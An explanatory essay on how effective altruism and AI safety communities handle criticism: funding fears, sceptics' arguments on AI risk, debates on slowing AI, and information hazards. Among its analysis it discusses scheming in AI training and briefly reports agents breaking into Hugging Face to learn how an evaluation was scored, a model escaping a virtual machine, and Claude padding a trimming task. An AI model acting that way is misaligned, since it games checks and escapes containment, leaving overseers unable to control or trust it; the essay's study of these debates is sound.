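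One commenter had criticised eleven organisations, including MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and thought it had been good for them overall. When Michael Plant, a philosopher, dismissed leaders' promises not to punish critics as mere talk, someone reminded him that GiveWell had paid him tens of thousands of dollars for his criticism and started a contest to get more. Plant answered that prizes may reduce people's fears without removing them, and that people were still using burner accounts just after a large prize for criticism had ended. Another participant thought the kind of criticism mattered, because Plant had challenged a method, which is much safer than pointing out a conflict of interest or questioning who holds power.

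These successful critics are a biased sample, because anyone whose criticism ended their career in the field is less likely to be on the forum discussing it. Someone told one of these critics, who had benefited from saying controversial things, that the critic was close to the leadership, was unusually disagreeable, and mostly defended views that the movement's elite already held.

In at least one story on the other side, an anonymous commenter wrote that an influential senior figure had explicitly refused to support their project because of their opinions. The senior figure hadn't said which opinions, but the commenter inferred that the reason was their criticism of the movement's leaders and organisations, because nobody had ever called their other views a problem. Nobody can check this without names, which the commenter wouldn't give until leaders showed more interest in finding such cases.

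Another source of suspicion was a proposal at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation in the movement, to score conference applicants. According to the press report that commenters discussed, people who worked on global poverty or climate change got low scores, and those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations got the highest. The organisation dropped the idea. Commenters disagreed about whether the scores rewarded people for sharing the movement's goals or for agreeing with its conclusions.

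Funders have the same difficulty, because a funder who thinks a critic's views are wrong will expect the critic's project to achieve less and may reject it in good faith. To the critic, this looks just like retaliation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was open about its reasons for withdrawing its recommendation for John Wentworth, so outsiders can debate them. When a funder gives no reasons, applicants have to guess, and those who have criticised the funder can easily suspect that their criticism was the reason. ConcernedEAs, a group that had published a long anonymous critique of the movement, said it would probably stay anonymous until there were costly signals that deep criticism was safe. Above all, it wanted people with a wider range of views to decide on grants and hiring.

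### A better survey

All of these accounts come from people who chose to give them, so they can show that some people in effective altruism hold back for fear of losing money or work, but not what percentage do. Most are also about effective altruism in general, and AI safety researchers may be more or less fearful than the rest.

A better survey would draw a random sample of people who have held accounts on LessWrong or the EA Forum, including those who no longer post, and a separate sample of grant applicants. It would ask separately whether harsh comments, lack of time, the perceived bar for posting, a sense of futility, or worries about funding had kept them from speaking up.

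Some respondents wouldn't trust a promise of anonymity. Survey researchers can address this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half does the same with those four plus a fifth, such as "I have withheld a criticism because it might cost me a grant". If the first group averages 1.90 and the second 2.15, about 25% of people have withheld a criticism for that reason, and the survey has found this without anyone having to admit it. The method needs a large sample. With 500 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

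The survey should also ask people what criticisms they withheld. Their silence would matter much less if most of these were weak or familiar than if a few exposed a serious flaw in a plan that funders were about to support.

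## Do arguments that the risk is smaller get a fair hearing?

Some people who think their colleagues exaggerate the danger from AI have published detailed objections under their own names, so anyone can look up how others responded. A critic can get a fair hearing and still lose the argument, so judging whether a hearing was fair takes a standard that doesn't depend on who was right.

The philosopher of science Helen Longino offered one in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and refined it in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She argued that a community's criticism is healthy only if it meets four conditions:

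- Public venues: there are recognised places where people can publish criticism.
- Uptake: members respond to criticism, and over time some of them change their views because of it. Putting up with critics isn't enough.
- Shared standards: critics and their targets accept some of the same tests of a good argument, so a critic can show that a claim fails by the community's own rules.
- Tempered equality of authority: people weigh an argument by its merits and not by the speaker's power. Equality is "tempered" because real expertise can still count.

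By this standard, a community has heard and rejected an objection if someone answered its actual point with a reason the critic could dispute. If nobody did, the community ignored the objection, even if many people upvoted it.

### Christiano against Yudkowsky

In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Two weeks later Paul Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He began with 19 points of agreement, including that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. In the comments he put the risk of losing control this way at about 20%, so he was a sceptic only by comparison with Yudkowsky.

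Christiano accepted that people must align the first truly dangerous system correctly on the first try. But he argued that they can learn useful things before then, because they can already experiment on small-scale versions of the problem. He also argued that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should be able to greatly speed up alignment research too.

Another disagreement was about whether evolution is a good comparison for AI training. Pessimists often point out that natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people ended up wanting many other things. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because breeders choose what to select for, as AI developers do. He thought people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly.

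Christiano bluntly called some of Yudkowsky's reasoning "sloppy" and "wildly overconfident", and this did him no harm. His post reached 888 points and Yudkowsky's 908, which at one time made them the two highest-scoring posts on LessWrong. Another researcher went through Christiano's claims and disputed several, and Christiano conceded that one was wrong. Yudkowsky kept his view, as his 2025 book shows, but a criticism can be taken seriously even if its target doesn't give in.

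The case is weaker evidence of openness than the score suggests. According to a later review of the post on the site, most people in the safety groups at AI companies were already closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky. Christiano was also one of the best-known researchers in the field. He described his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", and a newcomer who submitted a list of unargued claims might not have got past the moderators. (Yudkowsky's fame presumably helped his list too.)

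The comments reveal more about people with less standing. One reader had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky and mentioned it only after Christiano posted his. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. Several said yes and blamed Yudkowsky. One told him his contempt for other people's proposals had taught nearly everyone except a few famous researchers to shut up. Another said they would never post their criticisms, because even if Yudkowsky didn't reply with a put-down, somebody who had learned from him would. A third thought people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a much higher standard than those who agreed.

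Others gave more ordinary reasons for staying quiet. One had read Yudkowsky's list closely and disagreed with much of it, but hadn't written a reply because it didn't seem likely to be useful. Another guessed that the usual reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear, and thought LessWrong was good at showing that it valued high-quality criticism. These accounts include both fear and a sense that speaking up is futile, which are also reasons office workers stay quiet. Asch found that one ally makes it much easier to disagree with a majority, and Christiano seems to have been that ally for some readers.

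### Grace's gaps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Katja Grace divided the usual argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI into three steps and looked for gaps in each. The steps are that very capable AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad for people, and that systems with bad goals will then take control of the future.

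Part of the first step is the idea that a system with inconsistent preferences will tend to fix them and so come to pursue a single goal relentlessly. Grace imagined a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before. Grace suspected that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but said she didn't know.

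She challenged the second step by questioning Yudkowsky's claim that human values are "fragile", meaning that an AI that lacked just one of them, such as a dislike of boredom, might create a worthless future. She wrote that leaving out boredom is like leaving out the nose when you draw a face from memory. AI systems that learn from thousands of photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. They may come close enough to human values if they learn them from examples as well as they learn faces.

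Nate Soares, who later co-wrote the 2025 book with Yudkowsky, replied on Twitter that he would be impressed when the image an AI rates as *most* face-like looked human. Other readers explained that a typical image from a face generator looks fine, but an AI that pursues a goal searches for the most extreme case, and the picture that scores highest on its test for faces may look nothing like a face. Someone answered that agents don't normally try to maximise their own concepts, and that a person who wants a good relationship, for example, isn't looking for whatever would most strongly trigger the thought "good relationship". Nobody settled the matter, but people responded to the point Grace had made.

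Jenner and Treutlein (2022) also gave Grace a longer answer in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, arguing point by point that existing work already dealt with her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoided them. They argued that even if AI systems only slightly more capable than people do best by working within society's rules, some later system will be strong enough to take over. A reader objected that the strength needed for a takeover will keep rising as people get better at controlling AI and use some AI systems to guard against others.

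LessWrong's moderators curated Grace's post, even though the moderator who announced it disagreed with most of its arguments. Soares thanked her for saying something that might be unpopular, but said he probably wouldn't find time for more than a tweet. One tweet is little engagement from a leading proponent of the risk case, although Jenner and Treutlein's response made up for it.

Grace's post also prompted at least one commenter to publish a similar post, which they had held back for three months after failing to get the point across to people. Moderators could not have known about it, and a promise of gentler treatment would not have led the commenter to publish it.

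Grace thought AI catastrophe was a reasonable worry but couldn't see how anyone became nearly certain of it. In the same year, she argued for considering whether to slow AI down.

### The counting argument

Many people in the field worry about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it can safely pursue its own. The researcher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report examining the reasons to expect scheming, including a counting argument. The argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal could do well in training by pretending, whereas an honest AI needs a fairly specific goal. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, training will probably produce one.

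Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Suppose you train a neural network to add two numbers from 0 to 9,999, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs as examples. The rules that get those 992 sums right and most of the others wrong vastly outnumber the correct rule. In practice such networks learn to add, though by the counting argument they should merely memorise their examples. So the number of bad possibilities is weak evidence of what training will find. Belrose and Pope also rejected the other arguments for scheming, and put the chance that it will arise spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

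Carlsmith welcomed the criticism. He wrote that these arguments had received far too little direct attention given how central they were, and that it would be excellent news if they were all wrong. But he preferred a looser version, which holds that the possibility of scheming deserves some weight because there seem to be many ways to become a schemer. He also denied that Belrose and Pope had covered all the main arguments.

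Evan Hubinger, another researcher who had used counting arguments, was much more annoyed. He thought they hadn't understood his argument at all, because he counted programs, not rules. To see why this matters, suppose every program is 20 bits long. A simple rule takes 5 bits to write, so the other 15 can be anything, and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs carry it out. A complicated rule that memorises the examples takes 15 bits, leaving 5 free, so only 2⁵ = 32 programs carry it out. Even if 500 different memorising rules fit the examples, they account for only 16,000 programs, about half as many as the simple rule. A count of programs can therefore correctly predict that networks will learn to add.

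Whether counting programs predicts scheming depends on which goals are simple for a neural network, and nobody knows how to measure that. One participant had discussed the issue with dozens of people, none of whom had mentioned Hubinger's version of the argument. Another thought Belrose and Pope had misread Hubinger, but still called the written versions of his argument very hand-wavy.

This looks like a failure of shared standards. LessWrong asks sceptical newcomers to engage with the detailed arguments for AI risk. In this case, many people relied on an argument that existed mostly in talks and conversations, stated so loosely that two careful critics could attack the wrong version. Belrose and Pope can fairly be blamed for a sweeping claim, but the argument's defenders should have written it down properly first.

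The exchange changed some minds. During LessWrong's annual review of old posts, one reviewer gave the essay a "very grudging" +9 for its central point, then cut this to +1 after reading a comment by the researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argued that an AI already capable of long-term deception could do well in training whatever its goal, so training performance can't distinguish good goals from bad ones. The reviewer still thought that "you don't get what you train for" was too strong. In one experiment, an AI had learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level, where the coin always was, instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training rounds fixed the problem.

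A May 2026 post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, returned to the dispute, so people were still working on the objection two years later.

### Turner changes his mind, partly

Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a broader criticism in March 2024. He had argued in 2022 that much of the field misunderstood reinforcement learning, in which developers score an AI's behaviour and adjust the AI according to that score, called a reward. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which introduced many people to AI risk, assumed that this training tends to create a system that wants reward. Turner replied that the reward only determines how strongly each piece of behaviour changes the system, so it can shape the system without making the system want it.

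Turner said that because of the mistake, he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about AI systems that seek power. He worried that campaigners were asking for laws on the basis of bad arguments. He still listed other dangers from AI, including misuse by governments and people deliberately building AI agents to carry out huge projects. The post got 182 points, a good score for a post attacking the field's foundations.

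Turner partly reversed his position in comments on LessWrong in 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Turner wrote that this kind of cheating was far worse than he had expected, and that AI systems might come to care about reward above all. He acknowledged that he had overlooked that language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts they already have about it.

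He kept the theoretical half of his argument, that nothing in the equations guarantees that an AI will seek reward. When another user pressed him to give that up too, he called doing so "performative over-updating".

These events also count against Belrose and Pope's 0.1% estimate, though not decisively. An agent that cheats to get a better score isn't necessarily hiding a long-term plan. Even if schemers appear, the counting argument might still have been a bad reason to expect them.

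### Who left?

Turner is the clearest case of a critic who left. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, he wrote that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong because the site and parts of the community around it didn't meet his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". He put off explaining the details. He now says on his profile that he doesn't use the site much, although he still comments.

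His complaint was about how people behave, and it doesn't establish that they treated him badly for being less worried than they were. His high score doesn't rule that out either, since someone can get plenty of upvotes and still find the comments unbearable. Belrose and Pope first published their essay on their own blog, AI Optimists, and then copied it to LessWrong. When critics move elsewhere, their arguments stay public, but fewer of the people they disagree with will read them.

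A prolific EA Forum sceptic who uses the name Yarrow, and who doubts that AI as capable as people is coming soon, left on worse terms. In January 2026 the moderators limited Yarrow to two comments a week. Yarrow believed the moderators wanted a friendlier forum with less debate, and said that the community suppresses disagreement "pretty hard", at least about AI timelines. Yarrow had also reported people for using the laughing emoji to mock opponents, and felt that the reports had no effect.

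A moderator answered that the limit was a response to how Yarrow disagreed, not to the disagreement itself. He described sneering comments, overly literal readings of other people, and arguments that wore everyone down. He thought he remembered Yarrow once writing almost a fifth of the forum's words in a week. He cited Habryka's idea that criticism can take far more effort from other people than from the critic. He also said that moderators nearly always contacted people who misused the laughing emoji.

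One user who disagreed with Yarrow about AI thought that the limit was unjustified and that the people arguing with Yarrow had often behaved at least as badly. Another had too little free time to keep up with such long exchanges, and so thanked the moderators. Yarrow said they had asked which comments were the problem and never got an answer, but the moderator said he had tried to be specific.

The best evidence of whether the rules are even-handed would be how moderators treat equally prolific and irritating people who think that AI will soon kill everyone. Nobody outside the team could check this, because the forum had stopped announcing these decisions publicly. The moderator was considering bringing the announcements back, but he was reluctant partly because private warnings embarrass people less.

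### Critics from outside

Belrose, Pope, Grace and Turner knew the field's vocabulary. Critics who don't know it may get a polite hearing without much understanding on either side. One newcomer to the EA Forum argued that extinction forecasts are useless because nobody can forecast more than about ten years ahead, and suggested that experts make them because of biases. A regular urged the newcomer to stay and sorted the post's points into good, unconvincing and bad. The newcomer agreed that speculating about the experts' psychology wasn't useful, but still objected to costly policies.

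A philosopher and a colleague argued that the standard case for AI catastrophe is invalid because it uses one word in two senses. A forum reader asked the philosopher to describe a possible world in which the premises were true and the catastrophe didn't happen. He replied that their aim was more modest, and that they had looked for a sound argument, tried to repair the usual one, and failed. A philosopher would consider that a complete criticism, but the reader wanted to know what would actually happen. Neither was unreasonable, but they disagreed about what a critic has to show.

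*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and other scholars outside the field, raises a more basic concern. It argues that the field's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Careers advice, forecasts and prizes bring in people who share certain moral convictions, and those people then produce research that makes the convictions seem more urgent. If that is right, open debate on the forums isn't enough, because the people most likely to object never join. The argument doesn't show that the field's conclusions are wrong, since people also join a field because they find its arguments convincing. A sociologist could make a similar argument about most fields, including those critical of AI safety.

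The best-known division is between AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics is mainly about present harms such as biased decisions, and many people in the field regard talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms. Christiano, by contrast, complained that social and political pressure pushes people to talk about present conflicts and more "realistic" risks instead of catastrophe.

*Mind the Gap!* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and about 5% of the papers provided over 85% of the links between the two. How much separation the 80% figure shows depends on the relative sizes of the fields. If one field supplied 85% of the researchers and people chose co-authors at random, about 74% of pairs would still come from the same field (0.85² + 0.15²). People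 may also choose co-authors who work on the same problems without being hostile to the other field. The small number of connecting papers is more worrying, because contact between the fields could disappear if a few people moved on.

Sceptics can also fail to give opposing arguments a fair hearing. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas, so many of them can't have considered and rejected this argument. Their scepticism may explain why they knew less, since people who already find the subject implausible have little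 reason to study it, so the survey doesn't show that reading more would make them worry.

Some people who worry about AI risk are just as unfamiliar with the opposing arguments. Someone who compiled a list of objections to AI risk said it was partly inspired by a meetup of LessWrong readers who were very confident but hadn't heard several of the main counterarguments. An objection can get hundreds of votes and long replies on a forum without reaching people who share the forum's conclusions but don't follow its debates.

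### Which objections have lasted?

Sceptics have made several kinds of claim, and those about what AI can't do have proved least accurate. Grace described what the world would look like if each gap in the argument for AI risk mattered. In one of her scenarios, customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, like the image generator DALL-E, and companies easily avoid building agents. In fact, companies now compete to build agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Turner shared a security firm's August 2026 report that an OpenAI model had escaped three times from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain it. He had expected this, but not so soon.

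A forum that was hostile to people who said such things were decades away may have treated them unfairly, but it was right that they were mistaken. A forum can also give a friendly hearing to a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

Claims about AI motives are still unsettled. Grace's scenario in which AI systems turn out roughly as their trainers intended fits much of their everyday behaviour, but not all of it. Turner asked Anthropic's model Claude to trim the comments in a large software project. Claude deleted 20,000 lines, then met the line limit for the remaining files partly by rearranging more than 10,000 lines instead of cutting them. That wasn't what Turner wanted, but it also wasn't a secret plan to take over the world.

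Sceptics have repeatedly complained that claims about AI motives can't be tested, and of all their objections, this one has the best claim to have been noticed but not satisfactorily answered. In 2022, Christiano wished that Yudkowsky would make predictions that could be checked, and thought Yudkowsky would have lost many bets on such predictions over the previous decade. More recently, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on an analogy with evolution and offering no theory that data could refute. One defence is that an expert's intuitions can be right before the expert can explain them, which may be true but gives everyone else no reason to trust those intuitions.

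Claims about society have held up better than claims about capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly it has effects. They want institutional reform and more work on making society resilient.

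Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. One forum reader objected that they treated an unknowable risk as if it were small. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that would help even if the risk was negligible, and the reader asked why they shouldn't also want policies that would help if it was high. The reader added that their essay had many good parts and was far better than much of the current debate.

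It is too early to know whether the November essay will get a better answer. To refute it, forum members would have to show that AI could do catastrophic harm before slow-moving institutions adopt it or adapt to it. Pointing to another impressive model wouldn't be enough, because the essay predicts impressive models. How fast institutions move is partly a question about companies, governments and armies, so a reply written only by alignment researchers could misunderstand the essay as badly as Hubinger thought Belrose and Pope had misunderstood his argument.

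## Did caution about public statements keep ideas unsaid?

Some people who thought AI was more dangerous than their colleagues did, or who wanted governments to step in, kept quiet for a different reason from the sceptics. They worried about how politicians, the public and AI companies would react. Such worries can keep an idea unsaid for years, even if no moderator deletes a post and no funder threatens to withdraw a grant.

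### Slowing AI down

The clearest example is the idea of deliberately slowing AI development. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared extinction from AI had usually dismissed this option and then stopped thinking about it. They tried not to speed AI up, and some discussed slowing it at a later stage, but hardly anyone she knew considered slowing it right away. She stressed that she had seen only one part of a large community.

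Grace used "slowing down" to mean anything from cutting funding for AI in general to halting certain kinds of work until people were confident they were safe. She had no strong view on whether anybody should do it. A double standard bothered her most. Researchers had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superhuman machine, yet they rejected a campaign for caution because persuading so many people sounded too hard.

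Over several months she had collected people's reasons for not trying to slow AI development. Many were doubts that it would work. People said that reckless companies or China would get there first if the more careful companies slowed down, that regulators didn't understand the technology, and that any delay might be too short to matter.

Other reasons were more about relationships and self-image. Scott Alexander had listed the worry that campaigning for slower progress would mean "defecting" against AI developers, who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill was useful. Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Some people hoped that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives. Others heard "slow down AI" and thought of terrorism. Grace agreed with another writer that there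 seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject.

The argument about losing a race only works if AI is that kind of race, which Grace doubted. She used a simple game with two players. Building AI costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In an ordinary arms race, each player does better by building whatever the other does. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that building destroys everything both players have. Your average results are then:

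| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. With these payoffs, this holds when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% the game is an arms race again, and above 90% neither player should build. The payoffs are invented, and the thresholds depend heavily on them. If each player lost 1,000 units from extinction instead of 10, with the same prize for winning, copying would be the best policy from a risk of about 1% upwards.

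Grace answered the worry about "defecting" by arguing that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either. The median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, so many of them might welcome caution. She thought people who feared a backlash should say "we might get punished", because calling it "defection" implies that speaking up would be wrong.

People who favoured slowing AI but kept quiet to preserve the goodwill of AI companies were suppressing dissent, even if nobody at a company had asked them to, unlike people who had thought about the idea and expected it to fail. Grace's account can't show how many people were in each group. They may not have known themselves, because someone who dreads looking like a Luddite has a motive to find the race argument convincing.

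The LessWrong post *Our current big stupid* describes the same period more harshly. Its writer says that from 2013 to 2023, people who feared AI tried to stop others building dangerous systems by researching how to build AI, and considered it "gauche" to ask governments for a ban. They were then unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation. The writer calls this a gut feeling, but it identifies a real problem with silence, since people who won't discuss a policy don't draft one either.

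### From quasi-taboo to petition

The silence ended quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Grace's post may have helped end the silence, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before she published it, and GPT-4 came out just before the letter. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change came from breaking a taboo and how much came from technology that had begun to alarm people.

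According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. By 2026 the AI companies themselves were discussing a slowdown. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said at Davos that AI was progressing too fast and had called for regulation to make the industry's leaders slow down. In an essay quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic favoured having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, though it wouldn't pause alone.

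In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that it had 1,224 signatures, including Amodei's and that of OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted that co-founders and chief scientists were taking up a cause that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres used to lead. People still worried that a pause would help China, according to Fortune (2026), but they were now debating this openly.

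Some signatories were still cautious. In a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 entries (24%) were "Anonymous". These people may only have wanted to avoid reporters, but that is a high share for a letter that two of the main employers had endorsed. By a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed, and the views of the rest are unknown.

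The wording was cautious too. The signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, but they didn't say that one should start or mention extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI called this "softpedaling". He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean models that sometimes break into other companies' computers, or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose but thought this was right, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatories. Some of this caution didn't reach the public anyway. CBS News headlined its story on the letter *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

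### "A case for courage"

A year earlier, Soares (2025) had made a general argument against this sort of softening in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He accused "loads of people" in the community, especially in policy work, of being far too cowardly. He said they feared that superintelligence would kill everyone but talked to officials about terrorists and bioweapons because that sounded more respectable. He suspected that they mistook their own discomfort at saying something strange for a prediction of how listeners would react. His complaint was about content rather than tone, so people can follow his advice and still be polite.

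He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, such as superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But he also disclosed that famous people they had emailed without an introduction rarely answered, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

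The five out of seven figure comes from a tiny sample. Even if the authors had picked the seven people at random, which they didn't, the true share of such people willing to praise the book could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Soares argued that the endorsements would have been surprising even if he had chosen only the best ones. That is a fair reply to the question of whether any serious people will listen to the blunt version, but it doesn't show how many would be put off, because someone who dislikes the message can just say they are busy.

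Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the friend had helped to write and that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend thought that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought that requiring little more than annual safety reports had made the danger look minor, so politicians took the bill for ordinary meddling in a new industry. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both views. A critic asked which opponents of the bill would have supported a stronger one. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation.

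Others thought bluntness would do harm. *The title is reasonable* defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though its writer is less confident than they are. It lists complaints the writer had heard, including that the two were "crazy overconfident" and would damage the whole field's credibility.

Some commenters said they weren't hiding anything. One argued that, for someone who puts the risk at 25%, a coalition to stop AI could easily make things worse, so they couldn't honestly tell officials "this is ridiculous and should stop". The commenter noted that Iranian leftists had confidently said the same about the Shah's regime, and much turned out to depend on how it stopped. Another commenter replied that many people privately think "obviously I wish it would stop", but tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. The first agreed, admitted to having done this, and resolved to say the "obviously"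 part more often. This first-hand admission is better evidence of withheld opinions than the dinner.

Softening the message may not gain much support either. A worker at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, had expected people who joined over other issues to start worrying about extinction. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but got no uptake. The worker now wants PauseAI to put the risk of extinction first in everything it does.

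People who want to slow AI also complain about how colleagues respond to them. One commented on Soares's post that their bold proposals had been "downvoted into the ground without explanation". Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought rationalists and effective altruists went easy on AI company staff because they were friends, housemates and neighbours. He wanted people to call the staff evil and ostracise them until they quit.

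Miller's proposal met a lot of opposition but also got detailed answers. One member replied that calling a person evil closes off communication and makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Another believed that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, but wouldn't call most of them evil. The commenter who had complained about downvotes strongly disagreed with Miller but upvoted him to encourage people to propose big ideas.

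The thread put off at least one person whose support would have been useful. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, objected to comparisons with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann and wrote that they did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Another member replied that Barak should be able to understand why someone with their beliefs about the risk would judge his work so harshly. A year later Barak signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that Soares found too soft.

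### Information hazards

People sometimes keep an idea to themselves because they think it is an information hazard, a true idea whose spread could cause harm, such as a recipe for a deadly virus. In AI safety, the usual worry is that research meant to make AI safer will also help somebody make it more powerful. Publication can't be undone, so even people who aren't sure an idea is dangerous have a reason to wait.

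Nick Bostrom and two colleagues described another reason for caution, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten researchers independently discover a dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they all decide alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But if the community gives all ten a veto, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless idea dangerous, they will suppress that idea 65% of the time.

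Secrecy has sometimes worked. Grace mentions the physicists around Leo Szilard, who agreed to withhold nuclear results that might help Germany. One result they withheld was that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, but the secret was useful because it kept German scientists from correcting their mistake. A safety institute that keeps its work secret risks keeping its own researchers from correcting theirs.

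LessWrong's most notorious attempt to keep an idea secret made the idea famous. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might give people a reason to help create it by punishing those who had known it could exist but hadn't helped. Yudkowsky denounced the post, deleted it and banned discussion of the subject for about five years. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the monster that kills with a glance, and many outsiders came to think that LessWrong's members believed it.

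Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought the argument was correct. He feared that a stronger version might exist and saw no benefit to anyone in looking for it. If he was right that the argument failed, the post wasn't an information hazard in the strict sense, because the idea wasn't true. The ban also kept off the site the common objection that the machine, once it exists, has nothing to gain from punishing people, because punishment can't change what they did. Some readers had found the idea distressing and might have been glad to read that objection.

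In November 2018 MIRI adopted a much broader policy. Soares announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless somebody specifically decided to release them. Some of the work might help people build more powerful AI, and he thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to keep asking what was safe to share. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes withholding research, so MIRI was prepared to slow AI quietly years before most of the field would discuss doing it openly.

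At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that its private research had gone too slowly and that it was changing course. For two years, outsiders had been unable to judge whether the ideas were promising or point out why they might fail, though perhaps none could have helped. MIRI's public admission counts in its favour, since an institute that used secrecy to hide failure would not have made it. The secrecy policy also does not contradict Soares's later plea for courage, because telling a senator that AI may kill everyone does not reveal how to build such an AI.

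A habit of keeping technical methods secret can lead people to withhold opinions too. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that people had discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive because, they argued, a serious conversation about it would make AI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous the forecasts were.

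Readers who can't see a withheld idea can still ask who might misuse it and what those people currently lack, and whoever is withholding it should be able to answer. An answer such as "This would let a company train the same model for half the price" doesn't reveal the idea, and a trusted outsider with no stake in the answer could check it in confidence. If the idea is already in textbooks, there is no reason to keep it secret. A real hazard can justify withholding a method, but it rarely justifies withholding the fact that the method failed. Readers also have reason to be suspicious if an institute publishes impressive results despite the risk but cites risk when withholding embarrassing ones.

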